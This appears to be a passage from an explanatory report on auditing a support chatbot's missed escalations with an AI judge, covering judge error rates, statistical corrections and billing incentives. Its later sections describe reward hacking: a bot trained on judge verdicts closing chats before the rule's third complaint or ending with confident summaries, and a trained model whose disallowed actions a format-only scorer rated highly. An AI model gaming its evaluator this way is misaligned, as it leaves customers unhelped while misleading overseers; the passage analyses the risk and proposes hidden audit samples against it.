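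All these methods treat the reviewers' labels as correct. Im's two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.31 on whether the agent had complied with the policy, even after discussing the criteria. If reviewers disagree that much, the company has to fix its rubric before it can measure a judge's errors.

### When the judge needs testing again

The company has to measure the judge's error rates on contained conversations. The need for a person is often obvious in escalated conversations, so a judge might catch 95% of those cases but only 80% of missed escalations. If the company used the 95% rate, it would estimate a false omission rate of 6.3% instead of 7.5%.

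Small errors in specificity matter even more, because most contained conversations aren't misses. If the true specificity is 0.93 but the company uses 0.95, the corrected rate is 10.0%.

A new version of the bot can change both of the judge's error rates. Suppose the new version writes more reassuring replies, so the judge now catches only 60% of misses, and the true false omission rate rises from 7.5% to 9%. If the company still used the old error rates, it would calculate 6.6% and report an improvement.

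Fiedler shows that using one set of judge error rates for two models can reverse their ranking. Two language models answered biology questions, and the better one was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With shared error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction put the better model 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge. Neither 95% interval contained the true difference. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put the better model ahead but overstated its lead. A company comparing two bots should therefore have people label conversations from both.

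The company may also need new labels when its customers change. If only the share of misses changes, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works with old error rates, but prediction-powered inference needs a new sample, as Lee and colleagues demonstrate. If customers bring new kinds of problems, the error rates may change too, and then neither method works with old labels. Replacing the judge takes less work, because the company can run the new one on conversations that people have already labelled, provided nobody used those conversations to tune it.

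Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and saying whether the main result is corrected. The intervals can be wide. If the judge catches 24 of the 30 misses in a sample of 400, its sensitivity could be from 63% to 90%.

### When the verdict sets the bill or trains the bot

A judge's mistakes are harder to manage when someone benefits from them. Suppose a vendor charges $1.50 for each contained conversation that its own AI check passes, much as Zendesk does. If the judge flags 850 of the 8,000 conversations, the bill is $10,725. If it passes all of them, the bill is $12,000. Even without cheating, the vendor will push the bill up if it is less eager to investigate customers' complaints about wrongly billed conversations than to investigate good conversations it couldn't bill.

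Training the bot on the judge's verdicts is riskier, because the bot can learn whatever the judge mistakenly rewards. In an extreme example, *RewardFlow* (2026) trained a small language model on simulated household tasks, using scores from a fixed AI scorer. In four sampled attempts, the model took 100 actions, none of which the simulation allowed. All four attempts failed, but the scorer still rated the actions highly. The software had checked only the format of each action, so the setup was partly at fault, but a support company could easily make a similar mistake.

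For example, a bot trained against the rule in *SCOPE*'s escalation test might learn to close the chat after a customer's second complaint, because the rule requires a handoff only after the third. It could also learn to end every chat with a confident summary that makes the problem look solved. The flagged rate would fall even if no more customers got help.

Suppose training leaves the actual false omission rate at 7.5%, but the judge now catches only 30% of misses and wrongly flags 4% of the other conversations. The flagged rate falls from 10.6% to 6.0%. Correcting for the judge's old error rates then gives an estimated false omission rate of 1.3%. Reviewers reading a random 400 contained conversations would still find about 30 misses.

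The company therefore needs a hidden sample that neither the vendor nor the developers can use to adjust the bot or the judge. It should draw the sample at random from all contained conversations, including those the judge passed, and have people label the conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the labels affect the bill, someone employed by neither the vendor nor the buyer should do at least part of the labelling. After settling the month's bill and publishing the miss rate, the company can give those conversations to the developers and draw a new sample for the next month.
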